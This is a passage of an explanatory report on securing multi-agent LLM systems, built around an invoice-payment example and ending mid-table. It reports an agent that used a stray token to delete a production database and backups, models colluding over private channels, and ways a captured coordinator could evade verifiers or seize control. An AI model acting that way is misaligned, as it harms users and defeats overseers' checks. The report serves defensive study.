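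PlanTwin was tested on 60 invented tasks with four planners. None of the secrets in the files reached the planner, whereas a conventional filter for personal data let through 16.5% of them. Plan quality was scored from 0 to 1 by how well the approved operations matched the expected ones. Compared with letting the planner see everything, PlanTwin lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.81 with Kimi K2.5 and from 0.83 to 0.69 with Gemini 3 Flash. Since the score covers only the choice of operations, it doesn't show how often the tasks would have succeeded. The median time per task rose from 67 to 120 seconds with Kimi and from 14 to 45 with Gemini. A small local model that helped describe the files caused much of the delay, and simple rules can replace it.

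Even a simplified description can reveal which file it refers to. In another test, an adversary who knew the 15 candidate files matched a full description to the right one 94.1% of the time. Choosing among 15 files takes less than four bits of information, so a few broad categories are enough to identify one. PlanTwin therefore gives each detail a score and stops revealing details about a file once their scores add up to a set limit. When Yu and colleagues cut that limit to a quarter, plan quality fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

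These experiments measure what a curious planner could learn. They don't test one that gives harmful orders, but restricting orders should help there too. In the invoice run, step 6 could carry only the number of an open invoice, and the payments executor could look up the supplier, account and amount itself. With 12 invoices, each order would carry less than four bits. A hostile coordinator couldn't name a thief's account or inflate an amount, though it could pay an invoice the manager disputes. Jing's structured intents restrict orders in a similar way. Designers can restrict payment orders like this because they know every legitimate order in advance, but they can't list every instruction a programmer or researcher might need.

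### Why splitting a program is not enough

A message can have the right format and still contain a harmful value. Conventional software has the same problem, as Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*. They studied 25 popular programs and 36 interfaces at which developers might split a program into isolated parts, as OpenSSH's developers did. For each interface, they assumed that an attacker controlled the part on one side. Their testing tool then altered the values passing across it and recorded crashes on the other side.

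The tool found 629 distinct faults, and only three of the 39 combinations of program and interface had none. Of these faults, 379 let a captured part harm the program that called it, much as a hostile executor can harm the coordinator through its reports. The other 250 let a captured caller harm the part it called, much as a hostile coordinator can misuse the payments executor through its orders.

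Isolation alone gains little. For example, the image-processing program ImageMagick uses a library with a history of serious faults, so other researchers had proposed running that library in a separate process. But ImageMagick also gives the library a function that copies data to any memory address the library supplies. A compromised library can't write to ImageMagick's memory directly, but unless the address is checked, it can do so through this function, which defeats the separation.

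A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the fault, and Lefeuvre and colleagues call their findings potential vulnerabilities. But they demonstrated an attack that extracted secret keys from an isolated part of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They also found a roughly ten-year-old fault in sudo, a program that grants administrator rights.

Lefeuvre and colleagues found that an interface's safety depended more on the complexity of the data crossing it than on its number of functions. One web server module had a single function and 71 faults, while an interface with 47 functions had none. This favours orders made of a few simple values over orders that attach whole documents. The table applies four of the study's fault types to the payments executor.

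| Fault type | Equivalent in the invoice run | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a corrupted value | The order names a real supplier but an inflated amount | Compare the amount with the purchase order |
| Accepting requests in the wrong sequence | The order arrives before anyone has looked up the purchase order | Refuse payment until the lookup is complete |
| Checking shared data that can change before use | The coordinator edits the payment file after the check | Work from a private copy, or tie the approval to the exact bytes |
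| Leaking private data in a reply | The confirmation includes the account balance | Return only "paid" or "not paid" |

Lefeuvre and colleagues warn that repairing such faults often requires redesigning the interface and parts of the program behind it. For an agent system, defining the permitted values and the checks on them takes less work before connecting the coordinator to the payments executor than afterward.

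## How can the authority a coordinator hands out be capped and recalled?

Software outside the agents can cap delegated authority by giving each executor no more authority than the coordinator has and counting what each action uses up. This limits a misbehaving executor well but a misbehaving coordinator only loosely, because the coordinator's own limits have to cover everything its executors need. A separate broker that issues permissions one step at a time can limit the coordinator more tightly. Recalling authority after a fault is harder, because other agents may already be working from the faulty agent's output.

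### What passes down the chain

When the office manager orders the month's invoices paid, she gives authority to the coordinator, which passes it to the payments executor. This authority takes three forms. A permission is a rule that allows an action, such as sending a transfer. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that proves to the bank that its holder has the permission. A budget limits how much the holder may do, such as transferring at most $30,000 in total.

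Existing standards cover part of this. OAuth, which many websites use, lets a person authorise a program to act for them, and an extension can record a chain of programs acting for one another. But Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that these standards don't determine how authority should narrow at each handover and don't take account of what the programs have already done.

### The confused deputy

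The term "confused deputy", meaning a program tricked into misusing its authority, comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to change that file, though the user did not, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

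The invoice run has the same weakness if the file store is allowed to update the supplier register. Suppose a supplier's email asks the assistant to save an attached price list under the register's file name. The mail reader passes on the name, the coordinator orders the save, and the file store overwrites the register. Each component had permission for what it did, but the supplier who chose the name was not allowed to change the register.

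UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give a remedy for the compiler. The program that starts the compiler opens the output file under its own limited permissions, then passes the compiler the open file instead of a name. A user who can't open the billing file then can't make the compiler write to it. In the invoice run, an order to save an attachment would carry access only to the attachments folder.

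### Scopes that only shrink

Passing access along with each order makes clear whose authority an executor is using, but it doesn't limit how much the coordinator can pass on. Muruaga's design sets that limit by giving each agent a scope of four lists: the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not take in one session. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files or to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session.

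At each handover, trusted software calculates the new scope from the scope of the agent above and the scope that the new agent's role allows:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here p₀ is the manager, p₁ the coordinator and p₂ an executor. The symbol ⊓ combines two scopes into one that allows only the resources, actions and data classes found in both, and forbids every combination that either scope forbids. An executor can therefore never receive a resource that the coordinator lacks, and every prohibition on the coordinator also applies to the executor.

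A budget adds ceilings on quantities such as the number of handovers, irreversible effects and computing cost. One ceiling limits cumulative damage. The software gives every resource r a damage score, blast(r), from 0 to 1, and charges the budget before each action runs. An agent's maximal blast radius is then the set of resources that are in its scope and whose score still fits within its remaining budget:

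BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}

R(S(pᵢ)) is the list of resources in the agent's scope, β_max is its damage ceiling, and β_consumed is the amount already used. Muruaga proves that this set never grows from one agent to the next:

1. The executor's resources are a subset of the coordinator's, because the software keeps only those in both scopes.
2. The executor's ceiling can't be higher than the coordinator's, and it inherits everything the coordinator has already used. Its remaining budget therefore can't be larger.
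3. Any resource that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one. The executor's blast radius is therefore a subset of the coordinator's, and the same argument applies to every later handover.

As an illustration, a change to the supplier register in the invoice run scores 0.30, because one false account number affects every later payment. A single use of any other resource, including one payment from the bank account, scores 0.05. The coordinator has already ordered one mailbox search and one file lookup, which used 0.10.

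| | Coordinator | Payments executor |
|---|---|---|
| Resources its role allows | Mailbox, purchase orders, supplier register, bank account | Supplier register, bank account, payroll |
| Resources in its scope | All four | Supplier register, bank account |
| Damage ceiling | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Already used | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Remaining | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Maximal blast radius | All four | Supplier register, bank account |

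The payments executor loses authority over payroll because the coordinator never had it. After six payments, the executor has 0.25 of budget left, so it can no longer change the register. After eleven, the budget is used up and the software refuses a twelfth payment. The budget wouldn't stop one of those eleven payments from going to a thief. Muruaga leaves checks on an action's details, such as the payee, to other mechanisms.

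The proof also covers only a single chain. If the coordinator starts three payments executors and each inherits only the 0.10, they could make 33 payments between them and the theorem would still hold. To prevent this, the software has to count all of the coordinator's executors against one shared total.

### The loosest limit is at the top

The theorem gives useful protection against a captured payments executor, which can't reach the mailbox or payroll. If the coordinator is captured, the theorem guarantees only that the damage can't exceed what the manager authorised. Since each executor's scope is a subset of the coordinator's, the coordinator must hold every permission that any executor will need. Adding executors with new duties therefore widens the coordinator's scope, even if each executor's scope stays small.

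Muruaga notes that the theorem allows the limit to stay the same at every level, which would happen if each agent's role permitted everything the agent above it could do. The design's default settings, however, reduce the limit at each handover.

Muruaga tested the program on 99 delegation scenarios with two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result. These tests show that the program follows its own rules, but Muruaga also wrote the tests. A harder test used the AgentDojo benchmark and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model. With the program in place, the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

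Most of this protection came from the forbidden combinations and from a list of what the task required, fixed before the session, so it is not evidence that shrinking scopes helps. The protection also depends on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. In live AgentDojo runs, the defence lowered the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve held actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them.

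### A coordinator that can request but not use

The coordinator's scope has to be wide only because it passes on its own permissions. If a separate broker holds the manager's grant, the coordinator can request permissions for others without having any itself. In the invoice run, the broker would be ordinary software:

1. The manager's order goes to the broker as well as to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator asks the broker to let the payments executor pay invoice seven.
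3. The broker checks the request against the manager's order and the supplier register, which the coordinator can't change.
4. The broker issues a permission to the payments executor for that one payment. It expires once the payment goes through.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar arrangement for an agent that diagnoses a failed software release. The agent's ordinary identity can read logs and settings but change nothing. To undo the release, the agent proposes an action that names the service, the version to restore and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy check authorises that one operation, and the permission expires after the call. Jarmak favours broad read access but narrow write access because one organisation reported that agents that could see too little made decisions from incomplete information. The risk of broad read access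 is that anything an agent can read may end up in its output.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) applies the same idea to plan-then-execute systems. The planner may need no tools, or only a list of the executors' tools. The executor receives only the tool for its current step. If step one calculates a total and step two emails it, the executor has no email tool during step one, so hostile text it reads during that step can't make it send an email.

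The broker needs its own source of information about the task to decide which permissions each step needs. If permissions follow the coordinator's plan, a hostile coordinator can add a payment step and the executor will receive the payment tool. Even with independent information, a hostile coordinator could request every permission the broker's rules allow, one after another. Per-step permissions limit only what an attacker can do at any moment, so a budget across all the steps is needed to limit what it can do in total.

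### One credential for the data and its backup

None of these limits help if an agent can find a credential that bypasses them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, the agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

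Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion, which Railway's system carried out at once. Railway offered tokens restricted to a single project, but this one covered the whole account. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder of PocketOS says that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and had no warning that it could delete data.

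Jarmak describes what appears to be the same incident and attributes the damage to a single credential that gave access to both the live database and its backups. One mistake could therefore destroy both, even though they looked separate on a diagram. Jarmak reports that the backups could not be recovered, but Abdelwahab wrote within days of the deletion that Railway had recovered all the data and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

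PocketOS's agent was not a coordinator, but a stray token would get around a coordinator's limits in the same way, because the service accepts the token from anyone who presents it. Jarmak also warns that an agent that can't delete a backup directly might be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the permission rules or ask a less restricted service to delete it. The coordinator in the invoice run must therefore have no way to change the broker's rules.

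Jarmak recommends testing that a permission works for its intended use and fails for others. For example, a permission to pay invoice seven should work for invoice seven and fail for invoice eight. The test needs repeating whenever someone changes a role or a tool.

Large organisations also have to track which agents have which permissions. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for overseeing them. According to Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, Microsoft's identity service Entra is gaining daily reports on permissions that differ from the intended ones. A public preview also automates setting up agents' identities, adjusting their permissions and removing them when nobody needs them. These features should help find forgotten permissions, but a daily report is too slow to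 prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Why stopping the faulty agent is not enough

Withdrawing an agent's permissions prevents its next action, but doesn't stop other agents from acting on output they have already read. Suppose the file store gives the coordinator an outdated account number, the coordinator orders a payment to that account, and someone notices the error a minute later. Shutting down the file store won't stop the payment, because the payments executor already has the order.

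Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, measured this problem in a smart-home service. A planner issued a schedule once, at the start. An assistant used it to answer questions and control a desk lamp, while a separate automation agent ran two other devices without reading it. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks typically depended on the bad schedule. Another 13 faulty lamp commands were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13, because the assistant already had it in memory.

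### Selective containment

Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, stops only the work that the fault has reached. Its agents form a tree in which each receives no more authority than its parent has, as in Muruaga's design. They never hold the credentials for devices. Software on each machine carries their messages and commands, and can pause a task or withdraw one permission. Containment then works as follows:

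1. The software on each machine records what every agent reads, writes and orders. A central controller, also ordinary software, combines these records into a map of which outputs influenced which tasks.
2. An alert identifies a faulty output. The controller follows the map forward and marks every task that used the output, then every task that used the results of those tasks.
3. In the default mode, full quarantine, the controller pauses all the marked tasks, withdraws their permission to act and holds their pending commands.
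4. In the more selective mode, the controller looks for the cheapest set of restrictions that leaves no path from a marked task to a protected action, such as a device command. The cost of a restriction is mainly the healthy work it would interrupt.
5. Because agents keep working while the controller decides, the selective mode can place wider temporary holds. It releases them only after every machine has confirmed the final restrictions and the controller has caught up with the records.

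The selective mode counts a restriction only if it can take effect in time. By default, it allows 0.4 seconds for a machine to apply the restriction, plus a margin of 0.05 seconds. The controller therefore can't rely on a restriction to stop a payment that could go out in 0.3 seconds.

Zhan and colleagues compared several responses in 54 runs of scripted workflows, using the same alerts for each response. The last column gives the median share of at-risk healthy work that finished without having to be repeated.

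| Response | Runs with no faulty protected action after the alert | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Cut its future messages to others | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop its whole team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Block every protected action | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Stop every task downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective mode | 54 of 54 | 100% |

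Stopping the whole team usually failed because agents in other teams had already read the bad output. Blocking every protected action worked, but it also stopped agents that had never read that output, and it shut down the smart-home service's automation agent entirely. The two versions of Airlock differed most in ten runs where misbehaving agents kept starting new tasks. Full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while the selective mode kept all of it.

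### When the fault is at the top

In another test, language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby with real lamps. The researchers corrupted a calendar booking when either the top planner or one room's agent read it. In all six model set-ups, both versions of Airlock prevented any wrong lamp command or room announcement from going out after the alert. When the fault was in one room's agent, the other rooms carried out all 20 of their scheduled lamp commands. When it was in the top planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. A coordinator's output reaches nearly every other agent, so tracing its influence leaves less unaffected work to save.

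The selective mode still answered five of the six questions correctly, because only one concerned the corrupted booking. It did worse in the smart-home service with the late alert, where it stopped every faulty lamp command but let the assistant give about 33 answers based on the bad schedule, because the designers had not listed answers as protected. In the invoice run, the designers would need to protect the report to the manager as well as the payments.

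Airlock offers much less protection against a hostile coordinator, because Airlock can't act without an alert. In the main comparisons, Zhan and colleagues supplied an alert that correctly identified the faulty output. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit, but a hostile coordinator could stay within both. The researchers also exclude agents that adapt to evade the system.

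The controller can fall behind in large systems too. With 63 agents spread over 63 simulated sites, its records lagged by 52 to 91 seconds. In tests with 16 to 63 sites, 21 of 22 runs had at least one faulty protected action after the alert.

Airlock also can't undo an action that has already happened, such as a completed bank transfer. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel it. A similar delay between a payment order and the transfer would give people time to notice a fault and cancel the payment.

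## Can coordination be divided so that no component holds all of it?

Designers can divide coordination so that no single component can plan a theft, approve it and hide it. How much this helps depends on whether the components fail independently. Copies of one model can miss the same problem, and components that communicate privately may work together against the user. Designers can also remove the central model. Ordinary code can hand out the work instead, but it can't change a plan that turns out to be wrong. Agents can also pass tasks to one another, but this gives each agent in turn a chance to rewrite the whole task.

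### Five jobs in one component

A coordinator proposes plans, chooses among them, assigns the work, checks the results and reports to the person in charge. Suppose five separate components do these jobs in the invoice run, and one of them is hostile.

| Job | In the invoice run | What a hostile component could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Drafts lists of payments | Put a false payment in every draft, or leave out a real invoice |
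| Choosing | Picks one list | Pick the worst list on offer, but not add a payment to it |
| Assigning | Sends each payment to the payments executor | Withhold an order, or change one on the way |
| Checking | Compares the bank's confirmations with the list | Pass a false payment, or reject good ones until the work stops |
| Reporting | Tells the manager what happened | Hide a false payment, but not cause one |

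The assigning component is the most dangerous of the five because it can change an order after the others have approved it. To prevent this, the payments executor can itself check each order against the approved list, much as Jing's four-role design ties an approval to the exact bytes of a file.

A hostile proposer can now steal $1,240 unnoticed only if three other components fail. The chooser must accept the false payment, the checker must pass it, and the reporter must leave it out. Suppose each of them misses a false payment one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if they are copies of one model and always miss the same payments, all three miss it one time in ten, as often as a single component would.

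### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the general case for dividing coordination in an essay on what he calls open agencies. He contrasts them with a unitary agent, a single system that has its own goals, makes its own plans (perhaps in secret) and carries them out. An open agency splits this up:

- People state a goal in a prompt, and generative models produce several different plans. Most of the plans go unused.
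- Separate critics compare the plans and help with the selection. In later writing on "role architectures", Drexler reserves the choice itself for people.
- Different agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a bounded task, a schedule and a budget.
- Independent monitors evaluate the results, and their findings guide changes to the plan.

In the invoice run, three models could each draft a payment list from the manager's order and the company's records. A critic would mark the differences, the manager would choose a list, and the payments executor would pay a few invoices at a time. If only one draft included a twelfth payment, the comparison would reveal it.

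Drexler doesn't think every task needs divided coordination. A unitary agent may be fine for driving a car or playing a board game. His argument is about work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which combines many skills over a long period. For such work, he thinks that merging planning, decisions, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would have large drawbacks and do little to simplify the system. He also expects dividing these functions to make imperfect models safer to use, because a bad proposal or step does limited harm.

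The later writing adds that dividing the roles takes few extra resources. Similar roles may need only different prompts for the same model, and an extra check uses computing time instead of a paid employee. But components that share a model are also the most likely to share faults. Drexler's model calls for diverse and independent critics, and changing the prompt may not make them diverse or independent.

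### Soares's objection

The idea goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed a wide range of AI services in place of one general agent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that such a split must fail, because either the services are too limited to do the hard work, or one of them becomes so capable that it is dangerous by itself and its makers face the original problem.

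Drexler rejects the first possibility because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A model of any ability could fill any of the roles, so dividing the work need not weaken the system. He accepts that some components may be extremely capable and relies on equally capable ones to check them. This works only if the checkers don't collude with the components they check. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he repeats his 2019 claim that collusion among such systems "can readily be avoided".

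Some supporters of similar designs concede part of Soares's point. They agree that people could not safely give an open agency permanent control, but defend it as a compromise until someone knows how to build a system for which that would be safe.

The objection is weak for paying invoices, since a modest model can draft the list and an office manager can understand it. It is much stronger when only the proposer understands its plan, as might happen in drug design. People would then be choosing between summaries and relying on the critics to check whether those summaries were accurate.

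Others argue that a system can have goals that its parts lack. A language model that only answers prompts has no lasting aim, but scaffolding can turn it into an agent. The same could happen in a divided system. If the software keeps using whichever proposers get the most plans past the critic, the system will gradually shift toward plans that pass the critic, even though nobody gave any component that goal. Designers therefore have to test the whole system as well as each part.

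### Can a captured coordinator suppress its checks?

*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) claims that, in its architecture, a compromised coordinator can neither verify its own actions nor suppress their verification. Before and after each operation runs, verifiers check it against a contract that specifies the permitted inputs, conditions and results. Each verifier handles one contract, which the system identifies by its hash. A contract for payments might require a registered account and a matching purchase order.

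The argument considers three ways in which a captured coordinator might escape:

1. It verifies its own work. The design rules this out because the coordinator counts as an actor, and no component may be both an actor and a verifier.
2. It replaces a verifier with one of its own. If the new verifier has a different contract, the hashes don't match and the system alerts a person. If it has the same contract and applies it by fixed rules, it reaches the same verdicts as the old one, so the coordinator gains nothing.
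3. It skips the check. The log then has no entry for that check, and later verifiers detect the gap.

The first step assumes that the roles are separate in practice. If the coordinator can restart the verifier or change its settings, it can influence the verdict without holding the verifier's role.

The second step assumes that a replacement verifier follows the rules, but an attacker could install one that presents the right contract and approves everything. ElBendary requires these verifiers to be deterministic code with fixed rules, like a policy gate. That prevents persuasive text from swaying a sound verifier, but it doesn't stop an attacker from installing a malicious one. The simplest remedy is to give the coordinator no permission to install verifiers.

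The third step needs a log that no agent can alter. ElBendary states this assumption and leaves the log's design to future work. A gap may also be an accident, like the lost records in Jing's log. And if the payments executor doesn't wait for the check, the payment may go through before anyone finds the gap.

ElBendary supports all this with reasoned argument but has not formally proved or tested it. If the assumptions hold, a captured coordinator can't quietly remove a check that someone else controls, and a captured verifier can do limited damage because it handles only one contract. But a deterministic verifier, such as a policy gate, can't determine whether a permitted payment is justified. ElBendary leaves judgments about meaning to language models and classifiers, and doesn't guarantee how well they perform.

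### Critics that share the planner's blind spot

Sharing a model matters for those judgments. In *PlanFlip*, Yuhang Wang (2026) tested systems in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor carried it out, and a critic judged whether the plan and the results matched the user's goal. All three ran on the same model. The attacker disguised hostile text as ordinary tool output and put it in the planner's input, trying to change the goal, the order of the steps, the facts or the planner's role. Wang ran 3,479 tests on nine models, with tasks in finance, medicine, programming and travel.

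With GPT-4o, the critic flagged at most 5% of runs under any type of attack, and with Llama 3.3 it flagged none. The plans had changed considerably, but GPT-4o's plans also varied without an attack, so Wang had two judge models score how well each plan served the goal. Plans from runs without an attack scored 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had passed scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama.

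Wang then compared two checks. In one, the planner's own model rated how well each step served the goal. In the other, a different model wrote a second plan from the goal, without seeing the hostile text. Software then flagged the original plan if the two differed too much. The table shows the share of attacked plans that each check flagged.

| What the attack tried to change | GPT-4o, same model | GPT-4o, different model | Llama 3.3, same model | Llama 3.3, different model |
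|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 59% | 43% | 18% | 80% |
| The order of steps | 75% | 89% | 7% | 95% |
| The facts | 12% | 79% | 2% | 100% |
| The planner's role | 25% | 71% | 23% | 100% |

The different model did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but these figures probably overstate its performance. The same check flagged every attacked plan by DeepSeek-R1, although the attacks had not changed those plans. Two models can plan the same task differently even when neither has been attacked, so some of the other detections may also be false alarms.

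The evidence that the shared model causes the blind spot is also mixed. One of Wang's two judges was Llama 3.3, and its scores agreed closely with the other judge's, even on attacked plans, so Llama could apparently detect the problem when asked differently. In another comparison, Llama's critique of its own plans flagged between 30% and 100% of attacks, depending on the type, although Wang's text gives the figure as zero. The blind spot is much clearer in GPT-4o, whose critique of its own plans flagged at most 10%.

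Wang also concludes that more capable models are easier to attack, because GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, at 68%. But Wang counts an attack as successful when the system's own critic flags the plan. A high rate could therefore mean that GPT-5 is a weak planner or a good critic.

A second model is still worth having. In the invoice run, two different models can each list the invoice numbers to pay, and ordinary code can compare the lists. This is better than comparing the wording of two plans because correct lists should match exactly, so innocent differences would cause few false alarms.

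Wang's planners were sound models that had read hostile text. The case for a different model should be stronger if the planner itself is hostile, because every copy of that model would have the same backdoor or bad objective from training. But even different models aren't fully independent. Wang cites evidence that models with similar training tend to make the same errors.

### Collusion among components

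Components that don't share a fault could still cooperate against the user. Some people who find Drexler's argument on collusion convincing still think it requires careful design and many systems. They expect two highly capable systems set against each other without these constraints would probably collude.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied collusion in today's models. The agents worked together on tasks such as sharing out software jobs or transferring hospital patients. The researchers could calculate the best joint result, and therefore how far each agent fell short of what it could have achieved. They gave two agents a private channel and compared the outcome with that of a group that shared one public channel. They also had a language model score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

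| Effect of the private channel | Pair with ordinary instructions | Pair told to maximise its own joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage over the others | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The collusion score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to. But 11 of 19 models showed some advantage with the channel, which is close to the half expected by chance if the channel made no difference. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which might help them even if they weren't colluding. The result for pairs told to favour themselves is much stronger, and suggests that most of these models would collude if a hijacked or hostile component proposed it.

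The agents' messages were a poor guide to their behaviour. Across models, the pairs that wrote the most suspicious messages did not gain the largest advantage. Some agents planned to collude and then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. A monitor that reads only the messages would therefore miss some collusion and raise false alarms about agents that only talked about it.

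The damage also depended on who was in the group. In the hospital setting, one agent, the provisioner, controlled the shared resources. The researchers told some groups to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. Groups that included the provisioner ended 0.02 to 0.08 short of their best possible outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the hospital's overall result barely changed. Groups without the provisioner fell short by 0.20 to 0.32. Dividing coordination therefore helps less if one component keeps control of something that everyone needs, and the abuse may not cause a noticeable drop in overall performance.

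Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, such as the supplier register in the invoice run, both significantly reduced collusion. ElBendary argues that collusion would appear as a mismatch between the plan an agent submits after the work and the log of what it did. But if two agents kept an exchange out of both, the plan and the log would match.

Nakamura and colleagues knew in advance which agents were colluding, and most of their teams ran on a single model. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well a monitor would find colluders that hadn't been identified beforehand, or whether mixing models would make collusion harder.

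### Ordinary code as the scheduler

Some of the coordinator's jobs don't need a language model. *ADR-006* (2026) is a design record for Bernstein, a program that runs teams of coding agents. Bernstein uses ordinary code to decide which task runs next, which agent gets it and when to retry a failure. A model may divide a goal into tasks at the start, but users can supply their own task file instead. Models can also review finished work, and for risky changes a different model can give a second opinion.

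The developers chose this design mainly for reliability. In an earlier competition project, a language model managed the queues of work for about a dozen agents. It regularly stopped filling them, leaving the other agents idle, and better prompts didn't fix the problem. The developers also found its mistakes hard to reproduce, and each decision cost money. A scheduler written in code always gives the same answer for the same queue, so they can test it. They report no measurements, and the record contains no discussion of attacks.

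The security benefit is that nobody can persuade the scheduler to reorder the work or assign it to a different agent. In the invoice run, code could take each invoice in turn, request the purchase order and send matching payments to the executor. No model would then assign work, which was the most dangerous of the five jobs.

Like CaMeL's fixed program, the scheduler can't change the plan when a result shows that the plan was wrong. It also can't tell whether a task is ambiguous. To compensate, Bernstein lets users or agents add tasks to the queue at any time. This restores some flexibility, but a hostile agent could add its own task, which the scheduler would hand out like any other. To keep the security benefit, designers need to restrict who can add tasks and which kinds they can add. A hostile model that writes the original task list can also still plan harmful work, although a person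 can read the list before work begins.

### Passing tasks from agent to agent

Another way to remove the central model is to have each agent do what it can of a task and pass the rest to another agent it chooses, so that no agent holds the overall plan. This suits agents that belong to different organisations, such as a company and its suppliers, which may not accept a common coordinator.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, using teams of four agents. Each agent held some of the facts needed to answer a question, and one randomly chosen agent was malicious. The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol or on Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller open model. Without an attack, the GPT teams answered 91% of the questions correctly and the Qwen teams 38%.

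In the simplest attack, the malicious agent returned a false answer to the user. With GPT, the task reached that agent in 71% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and the attack succeeded in every run where it did. Rewriting the user's task before passing it on also worked every time the task reached the malicious agent. Corrupting an intermediate result was less reliable, succeeding 46% of the time with GPT and 86% with Qwen.

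The malicious agent could also make itself coordinator by editing the task to say that all work must pass through it and that only it could return the answer. With GPT, this multiplied the number of handovers by 12 and the running time by 2.7, and accuracy fell to 79%. Removing the coordinator from the design doesn't stop an agent from taking the role, because the others have no reliable way to check which agent is entitled to it. In a different attack, the malicious agent queried another agent about its past work and obtained 94% of the relevant records.

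Laws and colleagues' defence makes the history of each task hard to falsify:

1. The user signs the task digitally, along with a deadline and a list of agents that may work on it.
2. Each agent signs its result and the work it passes on. It also includes a hash of the previous message, which links the messages in a chain.
3. The next agent checks the whole chain before it starts, and rejects the task if anything has changed.
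4. If the user later suspects a problem, an auditor checks the chain again. A language model then reads the history and names the agent it considers responsible.

The chain exposed a rewritten task or a self-appointed coordinator during the work, because the altered task no longer matched what the user had signed. In these cases the system could only narrow the blame to the sender and the receiver, since either could be lying about the message. The signatures and checks added negligible delay.

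Signatures don't show whether an answer is true, so the auditor had to identify the other attacks afterwards. Counting both kinds of detection, the accusations included the malicious agent in 98% of cases. Average precision was 83% because some accusations named two agents. The corrupted intermediate result was the hardest attack to trace, at 83%.

Laws and colleagues told the auditor that an attack had happened, so these figures don't show how often it would accuse an innocent agent after an honest mistake. They also assume that malicious agents don't collude and that the auditor is trustworthy. Their defence therefore brings back one component that can read the whole history, although it can't give orders.

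The loss of a central view matters most for irreversible actions. An auditor can identify which agent sent $1,240 to the wrong account, but only after the bank has paid. A company could keep a policy gate in front of its own payments executor to check orders from any agent. But a gate that judges orders from many organisations needs its own copy of the facts, such as the supplier register, because no coordinator has collected them.

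## Which decisions should a person make, and do people catch bad ones?

People should decide the irreversible steps that fixed rules can't settle, such as whether to pay a bill the company may dispute. But they are an unreliable last check. In one experiment, people who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. In another, people shown an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55% of the requests that broke the user's instructions, and a fuller display cut that to 24%. Both experiments used short sessions, and neither tested a coordinator trying to deceive the reviewer.

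### Four places to ask for approval

An assistant can ask a person to approve its whole plan, each action, only irreversible actions, or changes to an approved plan. The table applies each option to the invoice run, in which eleven of the twelve invoices have matching purchase orders.

| Approval of | What the manager sees | What a hostile coordinator could leave out |
|---|---|---|
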